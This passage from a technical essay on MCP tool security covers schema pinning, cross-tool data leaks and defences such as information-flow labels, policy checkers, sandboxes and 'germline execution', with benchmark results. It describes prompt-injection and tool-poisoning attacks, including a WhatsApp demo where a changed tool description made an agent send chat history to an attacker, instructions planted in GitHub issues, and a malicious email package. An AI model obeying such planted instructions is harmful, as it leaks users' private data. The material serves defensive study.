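That is close to the minimum. The combined rule would also stop any of the 553 silently accepted schema changes that came with new wording, and the pilot does not report how many did. If all 159 changes that left the accepted calls untouched involved rewording, the total would be about 1,610. The total cannot exceed the full pin's 2,004. At best, the combined rule saves about 28% of the full pin's requests on existing tools, so most of the 68% saving is lost if the firm insists on reading changed text.

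The combined rule would still miss a narrowing that leaves the wording unchanged. Such a change adds no authority in the formal sense, but it can do harm because non-amplification limits what an agent can do with a tool, not how often it does something risky. Suppose a document-sharing tool requires a `visibility` argument with the permitted values `private` and `public`, and an update removes `private`. The new schema allows less than the old one, so SchemaCaps accepts it. The next time the agent tries to share a document privately, the call fails, and the model may retry with `public`, the only value left. Similarly, if the firm had approved `note` as an optional argument, a supplier could make it compulsory, and every call would then include text where few had before.

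The firm could close the first gap by setting its own limit, for example that `visibility` must be `private`. The client would then refuse the second call. The firm would need such a limit for every argument where one permitted value is much riskier than another.

For a firm with a dozen tools, eliminating a quarter of the requests hardly justifies a complicated checker whose answers nobody there can verify. SchemaCaps is more useful there for sorting requests than for suppressing them. The full pin detects every change, and the rule picks out the ones that widen an argument, so the office manager can read those first and more carefully.

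### What browser extensions show

Browsers have dealt with the same trade-off for years with extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. Each extension declares the permissions it needs. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, Chrome disables an extension when an update requires more privilege than the user has granted, and re-enables it only if the user accepts.

Chrome compares the warnings that the user would see, not the permissions themselves. A new permission therefore causes no interruption if it has no warning, as with storage, or if an earlier permission already implies it. This is similar to marking an argument as harmless in SchemaCaps. However, browser makers can decide once for everybody because their list of permissions is short and fixed, whereas tool suppliers invent their own arguments, so someone has to judge each one.

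If an extension drops a permission and later restores it, Chrome does not prompt users who had already granted it. A client with SchemaCaps would prompt the user again if an argument disappeared and returned, because it compares each update with the schema it last accepted. The extra prompt can be useful because the firm may have connected a server with confidential data in the meantime.

Asking users to approve new permissions when a tool updates also influences what suppliers do. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an extension that normally lost about 700 users a day. After an update that required one more permission, it lost 50,000 within a few days, although Maddock suspects that most of them had stopped using it. In response, he made the permission optional, to be requested only when a user needed the feature.

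Permission prompts can also appear when an update reduces authority. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, Palant (2017) describes replacing an extension's access to all websites with a list of about 200 domains. A test version of Firefox asked users to approve the narrower access as if it were new, and a user complained. Palant then considered restoring access to all websites to avoid more prompts after later updates. Pinning also triggers approval requests for changes that reduce a tool's authority, so it could lead suppliers to keep access broad for the same reason.

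SchemaCaps spares suppliers that annoyance but gives them a reason to publish an open schema from the beginning. They can then declare new arguments later without triggering a request, because the open schema already allowed them. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on the first review, where the reviewer should insist on a closed schema before approving the tool, as the firm did with `convert_currency`.

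MCP clients could copy how Firefox handles extension updates that ask for new permissions. If the user declines, the previous version stays installed and keeps working, as Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* explains. An MCP client can keep a tool's old definition, although it cannot keep the old version of a program that runs on the supplier's computers. Calls in the old form are still valid if only the description has changed or if the schema change is compatible. The client can then keep giving the model the approved text, reject arguments that are not in the approved schema, and hold the new definition until someone has read it.

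In the pilot, 1,387 of the full pin's 2,004 requests, or 69%, concerned changes of this kind. Someone would still have to read them, but they would not interrupt anybody's work. But the client should suspend the tool if a declared default has changed, because a call in the old form may now have a different effect, as with GitHub's repositories. A firm may also prefer to suspend any changed tool that receives confidential data, in case an intruder made the change.

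Suppose the currency company adds its optional `note` argument an hour before the firm's nightly run. If the firm is willing to send invoice amounts to a server that has just changed, the agent can convert them with the three arguments it has always used, without showing the model the fourth. Otherwise, the firm holds the invoices for the office manager.

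## How data passes from one tool to another

The `note` argument is risky because the assistant that fills it in can read the firm's invoices, while the currency company cannot. The accounting server releases an invoice because the bookkeeper has the right to see it, but that server cannot control what the model then writes in a call to someone else's server.

In a cross-tool transfer, the model puts data obtained through one tool into the arguments of another without the user intending it. The model may copy the data word for word, shorten it or rephrase it.

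Many useful tasks depend on moving data between tools. The converter needs the 4,200 dollar amount from the March invoice, but if the model puts the whole invoice in `note`, it also shares data that the bookkeeper never meant to share. Both transfers can happen in the same call, so a list of permitted tools cannot allow one and block the other.

Some cases are less clear. Suppose the bookkeeper wants the total of thirty unpaid dollar invoices in euros. The model can add them up and send the currency company one sum, or it can send each amount separately. The answer is the same, but with the second method the company learns how many unpaid invoices the firm has and how large each one is.

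### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on their behalf. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) lists this among the main threats to MCP systems and cites a 1988 article on it by Norm Hardy. The accounting server would refuse a request from the currency company, but it accepts the assistant's request because the assistant sends the bookkeeper's credentials. The client allows the call to the converter because the firm has approved that tool. Every step in Microsoft's invoice scenario is also authorised, and the weakness is in the trust between the systems.

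The same result can occur without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent is allowed to take each step, but together the steps send out salary data meant for internal use. The paper calls this permission laundering.

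The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend using Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" to think about such combinations. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The bookkeeper's assistant meets all three conditions with only two servers, because the invoices are private, customers can write comments on them, and the converter belongs to another company.

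### Routes for an unwanted transfer

A tool can collect extra context by defining an argument for it. In *MCP Tools*, Beretta, Carlock and Pease describe a Python formatting tool they wrote with an extra argument for the conversation so far. When they connected it to GitHub Copilot, the model filled the argument with part of its system prompt, a list of its other tools and details of the user's project. They add that a suggestive argument name may be enough without any description, but they report no measurements. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a definition that has the model forward all earlier messages, but only when the user types an everyday phrase. If the bookkeeper had discussed invoices in that conversation, the supplier would receive those messages too.

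Another route is shadowing, in which a definition from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool or leads it to pick a different tool. In an example from Beretta and colleagues, the description of a daily quotation tool contains an instruction to add a small fee to payments made with a different tool and divert the fee. As with the addition tool that interfered with emails, blocking calls to the malicious server would not help.

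A name collision occurs when two servers offer tools with the same or similar names. The Model Context Protocol recommends that names be unique within a server but makes no such recommendation across servers. Beretta and colleagues describe a second `read_text_file` tool that is advertised as a safer replacement for the original but skips the check on which folders it may read. If a call goes to the wrong server, that server's operator receives everything in the arguments, which for a tool that sends invoices would be the invoice.

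Finally, the instruction may be inside a tool result. Ntousakis describes an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server in which an attacker plants an instruction in a public project's issues. When a developer asks an agent to deal with the open issues, the agent reads the instruction, collects information from the developer's private projects and publishes it in the public one, even though GitHub's server is working as intended.

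### The messaging-history demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated two of these routes. In the first experiment, published on 7 April 2025, the researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the user's WhatsApp messages and to their own server. Their server offered a fact-of-the-day tool with a harmless description, which the user approved.

The next time the researchers' server started, it supplied a new tool description with instructions about the WhatsApp server's sending tool. The model changed the recipient of the user's next message to a number the researchers had chosen and added the chat history it had already read. The data left through WhatsApp, so the malicious server received no call. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the data, because the agent was reading and writing on the user's behalf. Cursor asked the user to confirm, but most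 of the message was beyond the edge of the dialog.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the model read the instructions and later leaked the user's contacts in an outgoing message. This attack was harder than the first, and the text from the first experiment worked only after the researchers adapted it to the format of the chat list. They suspect that models give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions. They report no success rates, and the models of spring 2025 are long out of date, but the route does not depend on any particular model.

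A pin on the full definition would have stopped the first experiment when the description changed. It would not have affected the second, because the WhatsApp server's definitions stayed the same. Their hashes would have matched, and any signatures would have been valid. Nobody can review a result in advance, so a client cannot pin it. The server could sign its results, but the message did come from the WhatsApp server, and the signature would only confirm that.

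### Separate sessions and separate names

The simplest defence is to keep confidential data and untrusted suppliers out of the same context. The bookkeeper could look up the invoice in a session with only the accounting server, then type 4,200 into a separate session with only the converter. The second session contains no invoices, so nothing in the converter's definition can make the model reveal one. The definition also cannot shadow `read_invoices`, which is available only in the first session. This separation holds only if the client carries no memories or files from one session to the other.

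Separating servers doesn't help if one server provides everything an attacker needs. The WhatsApp server supplies private messages, strangers' texts and a way to send data out. In that case the firm has to separate the tools, for example by reading messages in a session that has no sending tool.

Ntousakis proposes SAMOS, a system that does something similar automatically. A gateway labels each tool as handling high- or low-confidentiality data and tracks what the session has already accessed. In the GitHub case, an agent that has read a public issue can no longer read a private project in that session, so the private data never enters the context. A legitimate task that needs both would also fail. A tool that reads both public and private projects fits neither class, so Ntousakis suggests splitting it in two or having it return a label with each result. The only evidence for SAMOS is a case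 study of this attack, which gives no figures on how many legitimate tasks would fail.

The client can deal with name collisions by prefixing each tool name with a server identifier from its own settings, as in `accounting.read_invoices` and `currency.convert_currency`. The MCP specification recommends such prefixes for clients that merge tools from several servers. The prefix ensures that a call reaches the server whose tool the model selected and that approvals apply to the right tool. But if the currency company added a tool called `currency.read_invoices`, a persuasive description could still lead the model to choose it. The firm should therefore refuse any tool from an outside supplier whose name, ignoring the prefix, matches that of a trusted tool.

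### Limits on what a call can carry

A closed schema with narrow argument types limits how much data a single call can reveal. Suppose the client requires `amount` to be between 0.01 and 1,000,000 with at most two decimal places, and `from` and `to` to be on a list of 150 currency codes. The amount then has 10⁸ possible values, so one call can carry at most

log₂(10⁸ × 150 × 150) ≈ 41 bits,

or about five characters of ordinary text. A free-text argument of 500 characters has room for most of an invoice. Without limits on `amount`, the model could also encode text in a very long number. Since the bound applies to each call, a hundred disguised conversions could still carry about 500 characters, and the client should limit the number of calls too.

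#### Policies on argument values

A client can also enforce rules that depend on the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule may allow a message only if the recipient is Alice. The system blocks every call that no rule allows, without using a model to decide.

A language model uses the user's request to write an initial policy that sets which calls the agent may make, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A program called an SMT solver, which decides whether logical conditions can hold, checks whether every call the new policy allows was already allowed by the old one. If so, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

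On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. The agent used GPT-4o, and the system approved every expansion of the policy automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. On a second benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attackers' tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

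*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that an instruction planted in a tool result may lead the system to loosen its own limits. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody rejects bad expansions of the policy. The model that writes the initial policy also reads the tool definitions, and Shi and colleagues assume that everything it reads at this stage is trustworthy. A poisoned description could lead it to write an overly permissive policy, so the definitions have to be reviewed and pinned before the model reads them.

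Rules on values also don't check where a value came from. If `convert_currency` accepts any amount up to a million, 4,200 passes whether it is the total of the invoice the bookkeeper asked about or somebody's salary.

#### Inspection of outgoing arguments

Another control searches outgoing arguments for confidential content. Microsoft recommends its Purview software, which can block a call that contains sensitive data. Such filters are good at catching data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers or access keys. They are much less likely to stop a sentence saying that the firm's largest customer has stopped paying, and an attacker who can instruct the model can also tell it to rephrase the data. Inspection helps against accidents and crude attacks, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether an untrusted supplier may work alongside the invoices.

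### Labels that travel with the data

In information-flow control, the client labels data when it arrives, passes the labels on to everything derived from that data, and blocks transfers to recipients not cleared for those labels. The client therefore doesn't need to recognise confidential content by its wording. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this method to AI agents in a system called FIDES.

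A confidentiality label in FIDES can be the set of parties allowed to read a piece of data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. The client passes an argument to a tool only if everyone who can read what the tool receives is allowed to read that argument. Another label records whether the data is trusted, and the client refuses consequential actions, such as payments, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them.

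For the bookkeeper's question about the March invoice, a simple version would work as follows.

1. The firm's own settings give everything from `read_invoices` the label "finance" and clear `convert_currency` for public data only.
2. The accounting server returns the invoice, and the client labels it "finance" before giving it to the model.
3. The model proposes a conversion of 4200 from "USD" to "EUR". The client cannot tell which parts of the context influenced each argument, so it labels all three "finance".
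4. The client blocks the call, because the converter lacks clearance for that label. The currency company has received nothing.
5. The bookkeeper looks at the request and releases the amount alone. The firm's policy already permits the two currency codes, because each comes from a short list and reveals very little.
6. The client sends the call. The invoice keeps its label, so a later attempt to put the customer's name in `note` would be blocked again.

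The release in step 5 is called declassification. It should apply only to this value, this recipient and this call. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse the bookkeeper's permission for something else. The labels cannot control what the currency company's program does with the amount once it arrives.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted. If the client marked the converter's description as untrusted, everything the model wrote after reading it would be untrusted too, and the agent could take no consequential action. Reviewing and pinning the tool's definition gives the firm a reason to trust the description. If a poisoned description gets through, the confidentiality rule still prevents the model from sending the invoice to the currency company.

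### Summaries and computed values

Suppose the model summarises the invoices as "two large customers are more than sixty days late". The sentence contains no name, number or phrase from an invoice, so a text filter would probably miss it. The label still applies, because the model wrote the sentence with labelled data in its context.

The label also passes to values computed from the invoices, such as their total. This may be stricter than the firm wants, because it might be willing to disclose its annual revenue. No general formula determines when a computed value has lost enough detail to be harmless, so somebody has to decide whether to release it, taking earlier releases into account. If the currency company receives totals on Monday and Tuesday, and only one invoice was added in between, it can work out that invoice's amount by subtraction.

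With FIDES, a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text because the answer carries only one bit. One answer about an invoice reveals little, but fourteen well-chosen questions can identify any whole-dollar amount from 0 to 16,383, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384. A policy that releases such answers should therefore limit how many it releases about the same data.

Labels on arguments also don't cover information that an observer can infer from the pattern of calls. If the assistant contacts the converter only when a foreign customer is late, the currency company can count late customers without seeing a name. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap but decided against a stricter guarantee because it would prevent the agent from making almost any outside call after reading confidential data.

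The labels are sometimes too restrictive. Once the invoice is in the context, everything the model writes counts as "finance", including the name of a city in a later question about the weather. FIDES can avoid this by storing a tool's result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its content. If the task depends on the content, the model can query a separate model that has no tools and can only produce output in a prescribed form.

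### The cost of FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark in 2025. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With labels and enforced policies, the researchers counted no successes, meaning that no attack broke the policy. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers excluded after reading them. The excluded categories include actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only altered text.

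The protection made the agent considerably less useful. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | No policy | Policy, with labels on the whole context | Policy, with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

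Average completion across the four groups fell from 84% to 42% with simple labels and to 50% with FIDES. A better model reduced the loss; with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Today's models would probably do better, but they cannot recover all of the loss, because most of the failures the researchers examined were on tasks the policy is meant to block. Many banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

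The results are better evidence of resistance to planted instructions than of secrecy, since FIDES hid data from the model in the test only because it was untrusted, and not because it was confidential. A firm that wanted to label its invoices would have to find out for itself how much work the labels disrupted.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, prevents untrusted data from changing the agent's plan. According to Shi and colleagues, it derives the steps and the permitted flow of data from the user's request. Ntousakis adds that a custom Python interpreter enforces its rules. The bookkeeper's plan would be to read the invoice, take the amount and convert it. A customer's comment on the invoice could not add a step that sends an email. Shi and colleagues note that developers have to modify the agent's internals and that the agent becomes less useful. The approach suits a routine conversion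 better than a request to follow whatever instructions are in the latest email, because the plan for such a request depends on the email.

### ChainCaps and longer chains of tools

ChainCaps, Jiang and colleagues' answer to permission laundering, gives each value a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination combines an action with a scope, such as sending data to one web address or writing in one folder. When a tool *t* produces a result *y* from the values *x₁* to *xₖ*, the budget of the result is

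*B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)*,

where *Pass(t)* is the widest budget that the operator allows for that tool's results. The intersection can remove destinations but never add any. If the salary spreadsheet may only appear on screen and the industry figures may go anywhere, a summary of both may only appear on screen. The agent can show it to the user but cannot email it, however many further tools process it.

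The software runs as a proxy between client and servers, so neither has to be modified. It allows exceptions through a signed token that works once, for one exact request and for data from one origin. A bookkeeper could use such a token to release 4,200 dollars.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5.1, on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Attack success rates ranged from 25% to 68% without ChainCaps and from 0% to 4.8% with it. Agents using it still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The remaining failures mostly involved data moving in ways the proxy couldn't monitor, for example in a script the agent wrote and ran later.

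The loss of usefulness was small partly because of the choice of tasks. On a set of harder harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when it started each task with a fresh context. On recorded GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks and a stand-in for FIDES blocked 16.1%. This comparison is less favourable to ChainCaps than it looks, because the stand-in gave each value only a single level of secrecy. FIDES, as designed by Costa and colleagues, also allows sets of permitted readers, which are much closer to budgets.

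The results depended most on the manifests, the files that describe where data comes from and what each tool may do with it. In a separate test, the system blocked every attack and completed every harmless task when experts wrote the manifests. When the writers had a checklist to guide them, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% and completed half of the harmless tasks. The firm should write or check the manifest itself, because a malicious supplier could declare too large a budget for its own tool. This is an afternoon's work for two servers, but a company with hundreds of tools would need someone to maintain the files.

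### MCP's annotations and SEP-1913

Each firm would have less to write if servers labelled their own data in a standard way, but MCP does not yet provide such labels. `openWorldHint` indicates that a tool deals with outside parties, but not which data it may receive. Tool results can carry annotations for intended audience, priority and time of last change, but none for confidentiality.

As with `readOnlyHint`, clients must not rely on `openWorldHint` unless they trust the server. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers left each client to decide how much weight to give them. Cross-tool transfers call for caution because a supplier that wants the invoices has a reason to declare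 its own tool fit to receive them.

SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity annotations, including labels on tool results. Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises the proposal's rules for passing these annotations on. Within a session, sensitivity can rise but never fall. Once any source has raised a yes-or-no warning, it stays in force, and the record of where data came from grows as the data moves. The rule that sensitivity never falls is safe, but the firm's client would need its own procedure for releasing the 4,200 dollars.

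The client would still have to consider who supplied each of these labels. It can safely accept a label that makes data more restricted, since a false one causes only inconvenience. It should accept a label that makes data less restricted only if the label comes from a server the firm trusts with that data. The accounting server can reasonably label its own invoices, but the currency company must not set its own clearance.

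Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed SEP-1913 as a draft in April 2026. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November does not include it among the results planned for the coming months, but allows for unlisted work to enter the next release, which the maintainers plan for 30 March 2027. The roadmap's only item on annotations concerns the existing ones for audience and priority, which the maintainers may remove because few developers use them. Without waiting for the standard, the firm can use a client or gateway that supports labels and enter the two settings it needs: "finance" for whatever `read_invoices` returns and "public" as the clearance of `convert_currency`.

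## What a signed, unchanged tool can still leak

Labels can stop the client from sending an invoice to the wrong tool, but they don't control what a program does with data that the firm meant to send it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a server that stole emails without giving the model any hidden instruction. A developer had copied the MCP server of the email service Postmark and published the copy as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added a line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the same version and method.

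According to Koi, nothing else changed in that version, so a pin on the tool definitions would still have matched. A person reviewing the calls would have seen nothing wrong either, because the server added the extra recipient after the call had left the client. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes one in five of the 1,500 weekly downloads was in use.

Postmark says it had no part in the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that anyone who used the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the theft. Checking the publisher's identity would therefore have helped, but not if one of Postmark's own developers had added the line.

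A tool definition describes what a program does, but MCP doesn't make the program match it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%, had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out. Servers tend to repeat the same kind of mismatch, perhaps because their developers reuse templates, so many of these cases are probably careless rather than malicious.

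### Local packages and remote servers

If a server runs on the firm's own machine, the firm has a copy of its code. Someone can read the code, the publisher can sign it, and the firm can pin the exact version by its hash. A firm that had pinned `postmark-mcp` at version 1.0.15 would not have run the added line until it chose to upgrade.

The hash covers only the bytes in the package. *MCP-38* describes servers that load part of their code from elsewhere while running, so their behaviour can change without a new package. The firm should refuse such servers or block the download. It also has to pin the other packages that each server depends on.

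Reading the code is less reliable when the publisher has hidden something in it. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 signed releases that do their advertised job but also contain a hidden routine. After they obfuscated the code, a static scan flagged only one release. A trial run of three calls with decoy data flagged 28, but missed some releases whose routine waited for a later call or a particular document.

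A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code and get the same package byte for byte. This exposes only code that someone inserted between the source and the package. If the source itself contains a malicious line, the rebuilt package will contain it too. Rebuilding `postmark-mcp` from the impostor's source would have reproduced the blind copy. Comparing the package with Postmark's own repository would have revealed it.

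With a remote server, the firm has no code to read, hash or rebuild, and the supplier can run different programs for different customers.

### Carry-over and mixing

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm installs a signed document server on its own machine. One of the server's tools summarises documents locally. Another, `read_scan`, sends a scanned page to an outside text-recognition service and returns the text. The firm allows that service to see invoices, but not salaries.

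In the morning, the bookkeeper asks for a summary of a salary sheet. The server runs all day, and hidden code in it keeps a copy of the sheet. In the afternoon, the bookkeeper has an invoice scanned, and the code adds the salary sheet to the request for the text-recognition service. The signature is valid, the service is a permitted destination, and the client supplied only an invoice for that call. This kind of leak, carry-over, is not new. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) lists, among the ways a program can leak data, a service that stores data and later returns it to the service's owner.

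A tool can mix data from different documents without storing anything from earlier calls. Suppose the bookkeeper asks `read_scan` to read a travel agency's invoice and match the passengers to employees on the salary sheet. The tool needs both documents, but the text-recognition service needs only the invoice. Hidden code in the tool can send both to the service.

In either case, the tool breaks a rule that Aun and colleagues call invocation purity, which says that what a call sends to a destination must depend only on data that destination may see. Systems that label a tool's replies rely on a similar assumption. In a test with CaMeL's published code, a tool received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next. CaMeL labelled the second reply public because nothing private had gone into that call, and its policy then allowed the agent to send the text to an untrusted recipient.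 The test required the operator to have declared the tool free of side effects, an easy mistake to make about a trusted, signed tool.

### Sandboxes and outbound allowlists

A sandbox limits the files and other resources a program can use, and an outbound allowlist limits the addresses it can contact. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by giving each local MCP server a list of permissions, much as Android does for apps. In one test, a malicious server tried to steal a private key. With its network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with its file access also restricted, it could not read the key. The system also stopped an altered maps server from contacting an attacker's address instead of Google's.

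AgentBound's protections added less than a millisecond to typical operations. AgentBound can also draft the permissions from a server's source code. On 48 servers, the drafts agreed with handwritten lists on 96.5% of the individual entries. However, it drafted the permissions for the altered servers from their original code. A draft based on the altered code might have treated the malicious behaviour as a legitimate need, so a person should check each list against the tool's purpose.

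Some sandboxes enforce less than their settings suggest. According to its documentation, MCP Armor, an open-source sandbox for MCP tools, uses a Linux feature that filters connections by port number and not by host name, so a rule meant to allow one website on port 443 would let the tool reach any other on the same port. The firm should test its allowlist by trying to contact a host that is not on it. It should also keep its passwords out of the sandbox. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that containers, a common kind of sandbox, inherit no credentials or environment variables from the host machine.

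Even a correct allowlist doesn't inspect what a program sends to a permitted address. Aun and colleagues had a language model write variants of a note-reading tool, each with hidden code, and kept 91 that leaked data when nothing restrained them. An allowlist stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host and none of the 20 that used a permitted host. This split follows from how allowlists work, but the 78% overall success rate doesn't show how an allowlist would do against real attackers, because the researchers chose which kinds of variant to generate.

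The researchers also tested Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence released in May 2026. Its strongest settings enforce the rules inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and can reapply them for each call. With kernel enforcement on, it blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted host. The carry-over attack still leaked two protected documents through the permitted text-recognition service in all three trials of all seven configurations. Reapplying the rules made no difference because the process kept its memory between calls. Three trials per configuration are few, but the result is expected from the design. MCPGuard controls where a process may send data, and Meta does not claim that it checks which documents the data came from.

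An allowlist would probably not have stopped the Postmark theft either. The server had to contact Postmark to send any email, and the extra recipient was most likely part of that same request.

### A clean process and disposable copies

Restarting the tool for every call clears its memory, which prevents carry-over as long as the tool can't save data to disk or to another service. Restarting doesn't prevent mixing, because the new process still receives every document in the call.

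Aun and colleagues propose "germline execution", which also divides the documents within a call. The name comes from the biological theory that organisms do not pass traits acquired during life to their offspring. It handles the travel invoice and the salary sheet as follows.

1. At installation, the system verifies the tool's signature and starts a clean process. This process loads the code but never receives any user data.
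2. When a call arrives, a trusted program called the broker lists everyone who may receive something from it, in this case the text-recognition service and the assistant. The broker groups these recipients by what the firm allows them to see. The service may see the invoice, and the assistant may see both documents.
3. The broker checks that the clean process has no extra threads, open channels or shared writable memory through which data could pass between copies. It then makes a copy of the process for the service. This copy receives the invoice, but only the name of the salary sheet.
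4. The copy prepares its request. The broker sends it to the service, records the request and the reply, and destroys the copy.
5. The broker makes another copy for the assistant, with both documents. When this copy tries to contact the service, the broker sends nothing. It compares the new request with the recorded one and, if they match, supplies the recorded reply.
6. The copy matches the passengers to the employees and returns the result to the assistant. The broker labels the result with the restrictions of both documents and destroys the copy.

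Hidden code still runs, but it cannot send salary data to the service because neither copy of the tool has both the data and access to the service. It also cannot save the data for a later call, because neither copy is kept after the current one. A legitimate tool that needs to keep something between calls, such as a login token, can store it through the broker, which keeps data with different restrictions in separate stores.

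The broker forms the groups from the destinations that the tool declares in advance. If the broker instead waited until a copy with all the documents tried to contact the service, hidden code could leak one bit per call by deciding, from the salary sheet, whether to make contact. In a test, the outside service recovered all 64 bits of a secret in 64 calls under that design, and none when the groups were fixed in advance.

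### The guarantee and its assumptions

For any declared destination *d*, the researchers prove that

requests delivered to *d* = *F*(*m*, *X*, *s*, *t*, *R*).

Here *m* is the public information about the call, *X* is the contents of the documents that *d* may see, and *s* is the stored data that the copy serving *d* may use. *t* is the clock and random seed, which the broker sets, and *R* is the replies that the copy may receive. The function *F* depends on the tool's code, which may be malicious. The contents of the salary sheet are not among the inputs, so changing them cannot change what the text-recognition service receives, however the code disguises data.

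The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The copies can communicate only through the broker. The proof excludes signals sent by timing. Running the copies one after another cut a timing leak that the researchers measured from about 38–48 bits per second to at most 0.61.
- The clean process has never held user data.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the firm's labels are all correct.
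- The call's ordinary arguments and the names of documents are public. Every copy receives them, so a file called `redundancies-march.pdf` reveals something even if its contents stay protected.
- A reply from a destination may contain anything that destination was ever allowed to see, and the broker restricts it accordingly.

The guarantee covers only which data a request depends on, so a tool could still send a permitted service a harmful command that nobody wanted, such as a deletion. Germline execution might also have allowed the Postmark theft. Postmark is permitted to see the email, and the attacker's address was a fixed part of the code, so the request would have satisfied the formula. To stop the theft, the firm would need to check the outgoing email's recipients against those in the approved call.

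### How the defences compared

The main test used five MCP servers with planted documents, each containing a random marker. The researchers ran 51 attack cases three times against each defence and looked for markers at destinations that should not have received them. In the first four rows, each defence includes the ones above it.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
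| Labels on each tool reply | 108 (70.6%) |
| Sandbox and outbound allowlist | 51 (33.3%) |
| Fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution without separate copies | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The 5.9% comes from the researchers' own system with one part switched off, so that a single copy received all the documents in a call. The rate for signatures slightly overstates how often malicious tools leaked data, because in six of the 114 runs the agent itself forwarded the data.

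The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, and they could detect only markers in encodings they had thought to decode. Their finding of zero leaks is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the proof is, provided the prototype meets the proof's assumptions. For most firms, the earlier rows are more useful. A sandbox with an allowlist and a fresh process for each call, all methods already in common use, cut the number of runs with leaks from 108 to 15.

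Germline execution is also fairly fast. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 ms, compared with roughly 107 to 290 ms when the tool restarted each time. Each further copy added about 56 ms, so with three copies the advantage over a restart almost disappeared. In a separate test on a smaller machine, four official MCP servers handled 780 calls with their code unchanged and gave the same outputs as before, apart from the current time. Their median times rose from 1–18 ms to 39–110 ms, an increase that a user waiting for a language model would hardly notice.

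Preparation takes more work, because someone has to label the documents and decide what each destination may receive. The prototype runs Python servers on Linux, and a tool that keeps information only in memory loses it after each call.

Germline execution also raised few alerts (in 12 of the 153 attack runs), because the broker has nothing to compare unless a call needs several copies. The firm shouldn't take a lack of alerts as a sign that a tool is honest.

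### What the user of a remote server can do

The firm cannot put a remote server in a sandbox, restart it between calls or copy it from a clean state. OpenAI warns developers that a malicious remote server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context, and tells them to use only servers they trust.

Germline execution partly helps by assuming that a remote server's reply could contain anything the server was ever allowed to see. This prevents the reply from carrying old data to a less trusted recipient, but it can also block legitimate work. With one harmless remote tool, it stopped all three attempts to post publicly, while ordinary labels stopped one. Germline execution has no effect on what the supplier does with data already on its computers.

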